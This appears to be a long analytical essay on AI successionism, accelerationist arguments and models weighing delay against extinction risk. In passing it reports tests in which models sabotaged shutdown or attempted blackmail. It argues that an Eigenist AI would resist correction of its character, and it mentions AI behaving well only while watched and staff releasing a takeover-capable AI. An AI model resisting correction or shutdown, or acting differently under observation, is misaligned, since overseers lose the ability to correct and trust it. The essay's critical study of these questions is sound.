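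How good the offer is depends heavily on that growth. If total resources grew a billionfold, 0.01% would be 100,000 times what humanity has now. If they grew only a thousandfold, people would end up with a tenth of what they have now. People would break even at a ten-thousandfold increase, which may require resources from beyond the Earth.

The split also has to last, which Shulman and Bostrom consider the harder problem because the majority could take back the last 0.01% at any time, and a strict utilitarian would see some reason to. They suggest creating digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, and compare humans to minorities that people already protect at some expense, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it's acceptable to design a mind to consent. Many people would object to engineering a child's preferences that way, but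 the alternative would be to create minds with no particular reason to leave us anything.

Hendrycks complains that the 0.01% leaves humans living "in a terrarium" and shows where utilitarian priorities lie. He's right about the priorities of someone who values only total wellbeing. But Shulman and Bostrom aren't that dogmatic. They offer the split partly in case their moral theory is wrong, and they warn that a naive way of respecting digital minds could be disastrous for humanity.

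### Successors that feel nothing, and successors that killed everyone

Two imaginary cases show what each kind of successionist is committed to. In the first, machines replace humanity and build enormous structures across the galaxy, but never feel anything. Bostrom described such a society in *Superintelligence*, with every kind of technological marvel and no one whose welfare matters. For a total utilitarian, it contains no more value than an empty galaxy. Someone who values only intelligence or complexity should consider it a very good outcome.

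In his founding notes, Verdon tells readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence, because it would be at an evolutionary disadvantage compared with conscious minds. He gives little reason to believe this. Software already outperforms people at many tasks without any clear sign of consciousness, and if consciousness used up energy without improving results, competition would remove it. Someone who valued intelligence alone would have no reason to worry about zombies, so the reassurance suggests that Verdon cares about experience as well.

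In the second case, the successors are blissfully happy, but they came to power by killing everyone. This case is hard for total utilitarians. If eight billion people each lost 40 years of life, the total loss would be 320 billion years. A trillion digital minds, each enjoying life as much as a person does, would make that up in about four months. A total utilitarian can reply that the same bliss without the killing would be better still, and that agents who learn to abhor murder usually do more good. But if the only alternative were a modest human future, a total utilitarian would have to prefer the one in which the successors killed everyone.

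One reader of *Unpicking Extinction* takes the opposite view and finds it hard to imagine that anyone who murdered him would be a worthy successor. He doesn't mind humanity gradually turning into something else, and notes that people already alter themselves with transplants and implants. Sutton's condition that change be voluntary also rules out successors who kill, but Verdon's stated values don't, which is a serious gap in a theory about who should inherit the universe.

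### Hendrycks on utilitarians in AI companies

In his September 2026 essay, Hendrycks argues that utilitarians endanger humanity more than accelerationists do. He says that many influential people at AI companies lean towards utilitarianism, that they can advocate it openly because it sounds kind, and that the US public should regard it as an "insider threat". Utilitarians could be dangerous without wanting humans to go extinct. If voters decided to keep humans in charge permanently, an employee who expected this to prevent trillions of happy digital lives might release an AI capable of taking over, and accept some risk of human extinction.

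Hendrycks offers only weak evidence that anyone would do this. He lists friendships, marriages and former jobs that connect senior staff, mostly at Anthropic, to effective altruism. These ties don't show what anyone would do about extinction, and he concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse it. He also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, writing that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruling the world, not with democracy. A better example is the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely to get moral questions right.

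The essay also cites Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who guesses that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and that about 10% are comfortable with it because AI will be morally superior. Hendrycks treats the second group as utilitarians and concludes that they are twice as common as the first. But these are one person's guesses, and someone could think machines morally superior because they would be more honest or less cruel, without being a utilitarian. A survey might not give reliable numbers, since people have reason to hide these views. For example, one xAI employee announced that he no longer worked there because of what he had posted about AI philosophy.

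Utilitarians have good replies to the essay. A misaligned AI would pursue whatever goal its training happened to give it, rather than fill the galaxy with bliss. Anyone who wants happy successors therefore has a strong reason to solve alignment before building superintelligence, and so does anyone who wants humans to survive. The two groups would disagree only once engineers knew how to choose an AI's goals and had to decide which ones to give it.

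Most utilitarians who work on AI say they oppose extinction, and effective altruists have spent years and a great deal of money trying to prevent it. Their reasons may be that they doubt machines can feel, or fear that digital minds would suffer. Showing that a theory has unwelcome conclusions also doesn't refute it, since slave owners would have disliked the conclusions of impartial ethics.

A milder version of Hendrycks's worry has more support. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. It finds that all three endorse principles that could put human interests far below those of other beings, but then recommend fairly conservative policies. The books' authors evidently don't follow their principles to extremes, but an AI trained on those principles and asked to be consistent might.

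### Eigenism

Hendrycks has proposed an alternative. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that an agent should care about others in proportion to how connected they are to it. For an agent with identity *u*, the value of an outcome is

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is the wellbeing of being *i*, and c(i) is its connectedness to the agent, between 0 and 1. An egoist sets c to 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian sets it to 1 for everybody. Hendrycks wants something in between.

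He measures connectedness by how much of the agent's identity another being has, and divides the weight of each piece equally among everyone who has it. Imagine a woman whose identity consists of ten equal pieces. Six are hers alone, three are childhood memories that only she and her sister have, and one is the English language, which she shares with a billion people. Her own weight is (6 + 3/2)/10, or about 0.75. Her sister's is about 0.15, and each English-speaking stranger's is one ten-billionth. She should certainly not let a machine replace her family on the grounds that the machine would be happier.

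The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* points out that in Hendrycks's own illustrative figures, a person matters to herself about 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger does. One enjoyable meal for her would then outweigh feeding everyone in India. Her sister would count 1.5 billion times as much as a stranger. Torturing a million identical copies of Bob would also be hardly any worse than torturing one, because the copies would have to share the concern that Bob gets.

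The blogger also objects that similarity is the wrong reason to care. A father doesn't love his daughter because she resembles him, and he shouldn't rescue a stranger's child instead if that child resembles him more. He shouldn't give any weight to race either. Hendrycks answers that traits as common as race provide only "negligible reasons" for concern. This follows from his formula only because the trait is common. If only a thousand people share a trait, it counts a million times more for each of them than if a billion do. So the theory would give small, closed groups the strongest reasons to favour their own, and much prejudice takes this form.

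Partiality is not always prejudice. Parents may put their own children first without thinking other children matter less, and most moral theories allow some partiality of this kind. It becomes a problem when connectedness is made the measure of how much anyone matters.

Eigenism also gives less protection against AI than it seems to, because an AI that followed it would be partial to itself. Hendrycks hopes that AIs with long, distinctive histories with particular people would treat those people's flourishing as part of their own. He also thinks they would mind shutdown less, since an identity loses almost nothing when one of a thousand identical copies is shut down. But an AI might share much more with other AIs than with us, and under the formula it should then favour them. He expects an Eigenist AI to strongly resist updates that erase its memories or change its character. If engineers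 found something badly wrong with that character, the AI would have an ethical reason, by its own standards, to stop them from fixing it.

### Reasons to want humanity to survive

People who reject replacement don't need a formula, and most of them could start with the rights of those already alive. Killing someone who wants to live is wrong even if it makes room for somebody happier, and taking what she needs to survive isn't much better. This explains why the blissful killers would be doing wrong. But respecting these rights doesn't require humanity to last forever. If everyone freely decided not to have children, nobody's rights would be violated, and some people think there would be nothing wrong with humanity ending that way.

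On a person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad only through its effect on particular people, so failing to create a trillion happy machines wrongs nobody. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson, for whom morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". They object that a strict version would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people would accept only a weaker one. This defence of humanity also works only until the machines exist, because they then count as particular people with interests of their own, and some may have very strong claims. Anyone who relies on it should therefore want the decision made before the machines are built.

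Attachment gives people a different kind of reason to object to AI replacing humanity. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. A woman who loves her son wouldn't exchange him for a happier boy, even if she doesn't think he is the best boy in the world. People can feel the same way about humanity, including its languages, jokes and music. Even an AI that didn't share this attachment could see that replacing us would destroy something billions of people care about. Attachment can't justify everything, since people have also been attached to unjust institutions, but it seems enough to justify refusing to be replaced.

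Consent also matters, and de Garis's Terrans demanded it too. A majority can't consent to extinction on behalf of someone who voted against it. Voluntary change is more plausible if people alter themselves one at a time and leave others free to stay as they are. Even then, the choice wouldn't be very free if only augmented people could earn a living.

Moral uncertainty may be the most persuasive reason to wait for people who are drawn to succession. Someone might be 90% sure that a galaxy of happy machines would be better than a human one. If humans keep control, they can study consciousness for another century and still create the machines later, but nobody could undo a replacement by machines that turned out to feel nothing. *Unpicking Extinction* draws on Bostrom's version of this argument, that we should put off irreversible choices until we are wiser. The same caution counts against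 permanently banning digital minds, because they might have lives well worth living and the ban could be as hard to correct as a reckless launch.

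## The arguments for building superintelligence quickly

Waiting until we are wiser makes sense only if the wait does little harm. Marc Andreessen and many other accelerationists think it would do enormous harm to people who are already alive. Some appeal to physics instead, and others add that regulators couldn't make AI safe or stop it.

### Growth, and the people AI could save

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) names three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He thinks that rich countries are already losing population and that resources are limited, so only technology can keep raising living standards. He credits technology with the Green Revolution, which fed the hungry, and with vaccines. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that would speed up progress on all other problems.

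He is largely right about the history. Global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, and technology is a large part of the reason. His case for leaving technology to free markets is weaker, because governments built many of the sewers and ran the campaign that eradicated smallpox. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. This is a good reason to expect a cure discovered by AI to help far more people than its owners, but the estimate doesn't subtract the harm products do to bystanders.

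Andreessen infers that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that preventing AI from saving people "is a form of murder". Murder is the wrong word for a delay meant to prevent deaths. His point is still serious, because the victims of delay are easy to overlook when nobody can name, for example, the woman who will die in 2031 of a cancer that faster research would have cured in 2030. Andreessen doesn't give the numbers needed to weigh such deaths against a risk of extinction.

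The main objection is that people made past technologies safe by correcting them after they failed, and they may not be able to do this with superintelligence. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. Governments then withdrew the drug and demanded stricter trials. A superintelligent system, unlike a drug, might resist being withdrawn after its first serious failure.

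In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complains that those who fear it offer no testable hypothesis and can't say how we would know that the danger was getting close.

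The complaint about testing was stronger in 2023. Researchers have since run tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown program or tried to blackmail an executive, although these tests have serious weaknesses. The toaster comparison was always weak, because a machine doesn't need to be alive to pursue an objective. It also fits poorly with Andreessen's prediction, in the same essay, that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world". He needs AI to be powerful enough to transform medicine but passive enough to raise no question of control, and he doesn't explain why it would be both.

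His argument works better for AI in general than for superintelligence. A specialised system that predicts protein shapes can help find drugs without being able to outwit anyone. An accelerationist can reply that a superintelligent system would find many more drugs much sooner. That's probably true, but the benefit would then depend on the same abilities that make the system dangerous.

### The thermodynamic argument

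Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, makes a more unusual argument for building quickly. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes him telling the builders of AI that they were making an artificial god in the human image, while his movement was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

The argument behind the slogan uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still do work, like the energy in petrol or sunlight. Entropy is a measure of disorder, and it rises as that energy turns into waste heat. Beff claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. On his account, life spread because living things do this well, intelligence helped them find more energy, and markets direct energy to where civilisation can use it. He sees AI as the next step and thinks people should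 help it along.

For the physics he cites Jeremy England, who worked on self-replication at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England's starting point is that some events are much easier to run forwards than backwards. Billiard balls roll to a halt because friction turns their motion into heat. For the reverse to happen, the atoms in the cloth would all have to kick the balls back into motion at the right moment. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks gave an exact rule for this:

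probability of the reverse / probability of the original = e^(−Q/kT)

Q is the heat released, T is the temperature and k is a constant. If a process releases heat equal to 10 kT, the reverse is about 22,000 times less likely.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied this reasoning to a dividing bacterium. Division would be reversed if one of the two cells fell apart into the food it came from. To estimate how unlikely that is, he assumed that a bond in the cell's proteins lasts about 600 years, while the cell divides in 20 minutes. A process this hard to reverse must release at least about 85 kT of heat per bond. A real *E. coli* releases about 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum.

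The same calculation suggests why RNA may have come before DNA in the history of life. England considered a simple RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour. Copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts much longer, so copying it at the same speed would require releasing 16, more than the reaction can supply.

These results set a minimum amount of heat that replication must release, but they don't show that nature favours replicators that release more. England is impressed by how little heat the bacterium wastes. Kolchinsky (2024) disputes even the minimum. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, he argues that replicators decay into waste products and not back into their food, so no universal law connects how fast they grow, how fast they decay and how much heat they release.

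Beff relies more on a later idea of England's, dissipative adaptation. When an outside source keeps adding energy to a collection of matter, the matter may by chance take a shape that absorbs the energy well. If it then gives off that energy as heat, it can't easily return to its old shape. This can make matter look as if it has adapted to its energy source.

However, the heat released is only one of several terms in England's equation, and the others can outweigh it. A reader of *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay on LessWrong, quotes England's 2015 warning that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time". For example, a wine glass that vibrates to a singer's note may shatter, and the shards absorb very little. Physicists sympathetic to related ideas are also cautious. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy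 Production* (2026) offers a model in which evolution ends at the maximum rate of entropy production, but concedes that the general principle is still not "well understood or widely accepted".

The universe is also the wrong place to apply the theory. England's equations describe a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and receives energy from outside, and as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole does neither. If entropy were what counted, black holes would matter far more than life. In the discussion under the LessWrong essay, its writer imagines a civilisation that uses all the light of the Milky Way and prevents two small black holes from merging. By the writer's estimate, this one act would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could otherwise produce in 3 trillion years. (Standard figures for the galaxy's brightness give something nearer 100 billion, which is still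 several times the age of the universe.)

Even if Beff were right about the physics, he would still have to argue from what the universe does to what people ought to do. Nature killed almost half of all children for most of history, and nobody thinks doctors were wrong to interfere. One reader of his notes imagines a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because her death would return her nutrients to the universe.

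A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that when he raises this problem, accelerationists answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you'll lose. But if opposition is bound to fail, our help is unnecessary too. A more careful defence could be that cultures which value growth outlast those that don't, so growth is the value that survives. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that pursuing growth is right, because a culture can also survive by conquering its neighbours, and its survival doesn't justify the conquest.

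Andreessen wants to multiply energy use a thousandfold because, he says, people with more energy live better. This is a much stronger argument for energy than Beff's because it starts from something people already value. It also gives them a reason to stop increasing energy use if more energy no longer improved anyone's life.

### Markets and learning from use

Beff's case against regulation doesn't depend on thermodynamics. He argues that society is complex, that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. Andreessen reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner could collect the knowledge an economy needs because it is scattered among millions of people.

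Applied to AI, this means that nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system will fail. Users find problems its makers never thought to look for. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had looked good in the company's tests but flattered people excessively and praised their bad ideas. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

This is the best argument for speed, and its criticism applies to any safety test, since people can test only for what they have thought of. But Hayek's point was about directing production, and he didn't oppose all rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted bans on certain poisons and noted that prices don't account for the smoke a factory blows over its neighbours. A regulator needs to know much less to forbid the release of a system that helps people make nerve gas than a planner would need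 to know to run the AI industry.

Market discipline also works only if whoever causes the damage pays for it. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that costs a hundred times its value is no worse for its shareholders than one that just bankrupts it. Beff also cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness in a population rises faster when fitness varies more, and concludes that variety helps civilisation adapt. But fitness here means success at spreading, and AI systems could get better at spreading in ways that are bad for us.

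The more basic difficulty is that some harms allow no second attempt. Suppose each new generation of AI carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable disaster. If that risk never falls, the chance of getting safely through 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If the lessons of smaller failures halve the risk with each generation, the chance is about 98%. The chance of avoiding disaster therefore depends heavily on whether small failures teach engineers how to prevent the large one.

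An accelerationist can reasonably expect AI to fail in minor ways before it fails in serious ones, as real systems usually do. A world with years of experience of weak AI should also handle strong AI better than a world that kept it in the laboratory. For example, OpenAI's flattering model did fairly little harm and gave an early warning about what happens when companies train systems to please. The worry is about a system that behaves well because it is still weak or detects that people are watching. Its record would look excellent until a serious failure, and more months of ordinary use might not reveal the danger.

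Learning from use is an argument for releasing AI, which isn't the same as building it as fast as possible. People need time to find a system's faults and work out how to fix them. If a successor ten times as capable arrives before they finish, some of what they learned won't apply to it.

### Whether anyone could stop it

In the 2023 essay, Andreessen writes that AI "is like air" and will be everywhere. He argues that anyone can learn to build it from free courses, so stopping it would require a world government that monitors every computer. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". By contrast, *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes some circles for treating the arrival of AGI as an axiom and focusing on when it will come, how disruptive it will be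 and whether people can align it.

Other technologies provide some evidence that restraint is possible. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys about 20 years later. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although the remaining obstacles are probably not enormous. Restraint hasn't been perfect in neighbouring fields. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, but other scientists condemned him and a court sent him to prison for three years.

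Biological weapons are a harder test, because governments had already built them. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The treaty has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Even so, almost all states have joined the ban, and no country openly keeps such weapons today.

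Human cloning and biological weapons are fairly easy to restrict compared with AI. Few people want a cloned baby, and generals had doubts about weapons that depend on the wind and can infect their own troops. AI is already worth a lot of money to the companies that sell it, and governments want it too.

Nuclear power, Andreessen's own example, is a closer comparison. He complains in the manifesto that President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000 and that the country never built them. The United States has fewer than 100 working reactors. High costs were part of the reason, but Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. If he is right, caution held back a useful and profitable technology for half a century without a world government or the "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters"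 that he says restricting AI would take.

His claim that slowing AI is murder also assumes that somebody could slow it, so he can't consistently hold that restraint is impossible. He could more plausibly say that one country can slow its own AI but not everyone else's, which would turn the argument into one about rivals such as China.

The argument that AI is inevitable is more convincing for existing AI than for superintelligence. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. But the most powerful new models need huge data centres full of specialised chips that only a few factories can make, so governments could restrict this hardware. Restricting it becomes less effective as engineers find ways to train equally good models with less of it. A delay of some years therefore looks feasible, but a permanent ban would need constant enforcement.

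Even if a technology is certain to arrive, it could arrive at a better or worse time. Everyone dies eventually, but people still have reason to avoid dying early.

### From Twitter to the midterm elections

AI's backers have spent a lot of money protecting it from legislators, which they would have little reason to do if it couldn't be stopped. Much of this money goes through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest in AI, Leading the Future, has money from a16z and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

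Their main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state bill to regulate AI and then ran for Congress. Sledge (2026) analysed the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises his figures, reporting that Leading the Future and its main opponent, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Bores lost in June, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

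After that the accelerationist side became more careful. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. It had also passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction".

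In November, most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the PACs' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. That may be too strong, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nine losses for the crypto and AI industries in the first twelve competitive races called. But about $170 million of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups, according to figures in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), so we can learn fairly little about AI from the combined result.

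Accelerationism has also had government support. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The laboratories are divided. While Brockman was funding Leading the Future, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's side.

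The political campaign is very different from the movement of 2022 and 2023, which was largely anonymous people arguing on Twitter. Andreessen linked the two. In 2023 he had "e/acc" in his Twitter name, according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder*, and he put Beff first on his manifesto's list of "patron saints". But the campaign calls for light, uniform national rules, which a donor can want without caring about entropy or even expecting superintelligence.

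The older ideas persist. In April 2026, a16z published a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum (a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, 2026). The chapter list from a16z crypto shows that they spent more than 20 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation before reaching their "core disagreement". Verdon now runs Extropic, which designs computing hardware for AI, so he has a commercial interest in the growth he recommends.

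Andreessen argues that campaigns for regulation contain sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "Bootleggers", named after the two groups who gained from the American ban on alcohol. He advises readers to discount anyone who earns a living from fear of AI. By the same reasoning, they should discount investors who earn a living from AI. But a financial interest doesn't make someone's argument wrong, and the case for learning from use would be just as good if nobody made money from it.

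## How to weigh the cost of delay against the risk of extinction

Andreessen calls delaying AI a form of murder. Others have tried to calculate how much risk of extinction is worth taking to avoid the deaths that delay causes. They can agree on all the facts and still give opposite advice, because some count only people alive today and others also count everyone who might live later. Nick Bostrom has made arguments using each way of counting.

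### Bostrom in 2003 and in 2026

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by settling space late, while starlight goes unused. If our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars, and each could support 10 billion people, every century of delay loses 10²³ possible lives, or tens of trillions a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years wastes at most 1% of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. For someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

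On a person-affecting view, those trillions of people lose nothing by never existing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts that view and reaches very different results. He notes that 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With safe superintelligence, he thinks medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that building it kills everyone at once, then building it now raises life expectancy when

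(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

### A ten-year wait

A simpler example shows how much depends on who counts. Suppose that 0.75% of the people now alive die each year, which is close to the real figure, and that safe superintelligence would save everyone still living when it arrives. Suppose also that building it today carries a 10% risk of extinction. If we build now, 90% of people survive on average. If we wait ten years, 7.5% die in the meantime and 92.5% are left. Waiting saves more of them only if

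0.925 × (1 − new risk) > 0.90

so the risk has to fall below about 2.7%. Halving it to 5% isn't enough.

| | Build now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 10% | 5% |
| Expected share of people now alive who survive | 90% | 87.9% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 90% | 95% |

Using the same numbers from the table, someone who cares only about people now alive should build AI now, while someone who cares mostly about humanity's future should wait.

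If future generations count, a far smaller reduction in extinction risk is enough to justify delay. A ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million deaths. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth if humanity survives. Even if each of those who died would otherwise have enjoyed the equivalent of 20 more ordinary lives, reducing the risk by about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would make up for the loss.

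Waiting also carries a risk of extinction on this view, because something else might destroy humanity first. If other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the risk from AI would have to fall from 10% to about 9.1% over the decade to justify the wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these two kinds of risk against each other and was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole.

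The example leaves a lot out. Superintelligence might cure some diseases but not ageing, or its owners might keep the cures for themselves. Ordinary medicine will also save some of the people who would die during the wait. Outcomes other than rescue and extinction are possible, including a world in which people survive without any power. The example also counts all deaths equally, although most people who die during the wait will be old, while extinction would also kill every child.

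### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom's paper goes well beyond the choice between now and never. If safety work keeps reducing the risk, people should wait until another year of it would save fewer lives than the year would cost. He turns this into a formula:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to build at once. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%.

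These waits depend heavily on a simplification. Bostrom gets m₀ by dividing 1 by the 40 years people have left, so in his model 2.5% of them die every year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% a year, because most people die near the end of those 40 years rather than evenly throughout them. With 0.75% in the same formula, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years, or a little less if one allows for today's population growing older. So even someone who cares only about people now alive may have good reason to wait much longer than Bostrom calculates.

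The results also change with people's preferences, even when the technology stays the same. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and safety work reduces it by only a thousandth of its current level each year, it is best in the basic model to build immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, distant centuries matter much less to them and the best wait is 142 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, it is again best to build immediately.

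Bostrom then considers when a pause would do the most good. He sums up his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the system quickly and pause once it is finished. He expects safety research to speed up when engineers can test the finished system, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, where the system is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to pause for about nine months after finishing it. If people could also speed up its development, they should skip the five years entirely and pause for 1.3 years at the end.

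He doesn't treat this as a policy recommendation, partly because real pauses can backfire. A pause that comes too early might make people less willing to accept a second one when they need it. A pause might also move the work to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during it, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A short pause might also become a permanent ban.

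### Objections to counting only people now alive

In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want, for example, their children to be happy and the world not to end. A person-affecting view can count these wishes, since the people who have them are alive, but Bostrom's calculation mostly leaves them out. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the calculation as a complete moral view. He also thinks that concern for family roughly cancels out, because old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren and young people would accept more risk for their grandparents.

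That doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, and even a weak version of it makes a large difference. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's timing model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. The longer wait lowered the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

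Another reader pointed out that the simple calculation gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for a certainty that 97% of people die. By that calculation, a deal that kills 97% of humanity for certain and gives each survivor 1,400 years is about break-even. Bostrom replied that the calculation was meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable, although his paper lists the figure under the title "Acceptable AI-risk". He's right that a rise in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable, but that means the 97% figure is of very little use in deciding what anyone should do.

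The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. He is guessing, and people accept serious risks for much smaller benefits when they drive or have surgery. Some of the LessWrong readers also asked why Bostrom gave so little attention to other ways of saving lives. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence would be a good reason to wait longer, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. The more likely it is, the less reason there is to risk building superintelligence to escape old age.

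### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones starts with economic growth rather than medicine. In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, he supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year people use it. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. He asks how long they should keep using it.

They should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk. This happens when

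value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 today, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left-hand side rises until it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, they should run AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to become about 55 times richer if they survive. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached about 4%.

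In the second case, no amount of growth could justify a large risk of extinction. If the value of life at today's consumption is 6, it can never rise above 7, however rich people become. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify a one-time risk of at most one in seven. Most people in rich countries already have enough to eat, and buying still more goods would add little to their lives.

Longer lives change the answer because their value doesn't fall in the same way. A healthy year at 150 could be as good as a healthy year at 50. If AI doubled the time everyone had left, a one-time extinction risk of up to 50% would not lower their life expectancy. Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Curing diseases is therefore a much better argument for accelerationism than raising incomes, provided that the cures depend on the dangerous kind of AI.

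Jones's second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), is about spending money on safety. He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American regulators value preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person.

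The right amount to spend also depends on whether the money would reduce the risk. Even a very high risk wouldn't justify spending money that researchers had no useful way to use. Jones considers a wide range of possibilities and finds that spending at least 1% of national output each year is worthwhile in most of them, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, 1% would be around $300 billion a year. Accelerationists could support this kind of spending without accepting any delay, at least if the money didn't take chips and engineers away from making AI more capable.

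### Whether delay buys safety

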